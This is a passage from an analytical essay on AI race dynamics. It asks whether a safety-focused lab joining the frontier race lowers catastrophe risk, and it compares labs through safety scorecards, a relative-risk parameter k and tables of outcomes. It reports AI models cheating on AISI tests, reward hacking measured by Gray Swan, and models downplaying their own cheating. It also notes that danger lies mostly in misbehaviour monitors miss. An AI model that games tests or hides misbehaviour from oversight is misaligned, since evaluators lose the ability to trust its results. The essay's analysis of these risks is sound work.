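These responses are hard to tell apart. OpenAI's next pause, in September, covered more of its work than anything Anthropic announced, though it also followed further misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Neither company held back its products for long. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at about the time Anthropic described its pause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, by November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models were level on a general index of capability. Mowshowitz also mentions OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators", so OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise to match Anthropic on outside inspection.

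The pauses show that both labs will stop for a few weeks after a visible accident. But the case for a careful entrant depends on a lab being willing to stop for months, while a rival keeps going, because of a danger that hasn't yet caused an accident. None of the events of 2026 tested whether a lab would do that.

### Why these measures don't give a value for k

The next table divides one lab's result by the other's. It treats a lab's distance from a perfect score as if it measured danger, and for tests it uses the rate of misbehaviour.

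| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's figure divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index 2026, points below 4.3 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0.81 |
| AI Lab Watch 2025, points below 100 | 73 | 83 | 0.88 |
| AI Lab Watch 2025, scheming prevention only | 97 | 98 | 0.99 |
| AISI cheating test, one model each | 7.8% | 14.1% | 0.55 |
| AISI incident, share of runs | 21% | 3% | 7.3 |
| Gray Swan reward hacking, latest models | 4.1% | 0.8% | 5.1 |

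The number can be 0.55 or 7.3 depending on the test, so it isn't an estimate of k. The scorecard ratios look steadier only because both labs are so far from a perfect score. The scores also have no natural scale, so a two-point difference in a rating for written policies might correspond to a large difference in danger or none. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

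The behavioural tests measure something closer to danger, but not in the decisive system. AISI could count cheating because its staff and monitoring software caught it, whereas the decisive system would be dangerous mainly through misbehaviour that nobody catches. A lab that is good at removing the misbehaviour it can see may or may not be good at removing the rest. The models' own accounts are little help, because when AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Testing one model from each lab also captures little about which models the labs choose to build and what risks they take along the way.

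Present grades also leave out race pressure. They describe labs that can still correct most of their mistakes, whereas k refers to what a lab would do at the finish, with a rival close behind and perhaps trillions of dollars at stake.

The comparison also depends on which labs the entrant would replace. Suppose that labs like OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for four fifths of the incumbents' speed, that the rest belongs to labs twice as dangerous, and that the entrant is a tenth safer than the leaders. The average incumbent is then 1.2 times as dangerous as a leader, so k is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 0.75. The careless labs at the back lower the entrant's k, but only in proportion to their chance of winning. If xAI was unlikely to win, an entrant that is far safer than xAI but barely safer than OpenAI has a k only slightly below 1.

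### What different values of k would mean

The evidence doesn't pin down k, so the next table shows how the change in risk, in percentage points, depends on it. The table uses the central case of the simple race, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if the entrant stays out. The entrant has half the incumbents' combined original speed, which is roughly Anthropic's position if Google and OpenAI are its only equals.

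| How the incumbents respond | k = 0.9 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose 0.4 units of speed for each unit the entrant adds | +1.7 | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| They don't change | +3.2 | 0 | −2.4 |
| They gain 0.15 units of speed for each unit the entrant adds | +3.7 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| They keep their speed but become 5 percent riskier | +4.0 | +0.8 | −1.6 |

The careful lab's entry does harm in every row if the lab is 0.9 times as risky as its rivals, and good in every row if it is 0.2 times as risky. At 0.5, the result depends on how the incumbents respond. Two people can therefore agree about everything else in the race and still reach opposite conclusions about entry, because one thinks the careful lab is slightly safer than its rivals and the other thinks it is five times as safe.

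The table also assumes that a careful winner ends the danger from everyone else. If the winner prevents just half of that danger and the incumbents don't change, only the safest of the three entrants still helps.

The value of k also implies a limit on how far the incumbents could be from finishing, on average, before the entry became harmful. That limit depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. The first column below uses the simple race's rate of 0.2 a year and the second uses the 1.03 a year in Gan's scenario, with the incumbents' speed and care unchanged.

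| Relative risk k | Longest wait at 0.2 a year | Longest wait at 1.03 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 20 years | 4 years |

A lab that is a tenth safer than its rivals should join only when they are about to finish, which is also when a newcomer would find it hardest to catch up. A lab that joins ten years before the likely finish has to be at least three times as safe as its rivals at the slower rate of learning, and about eleven times as safe at the faster one.
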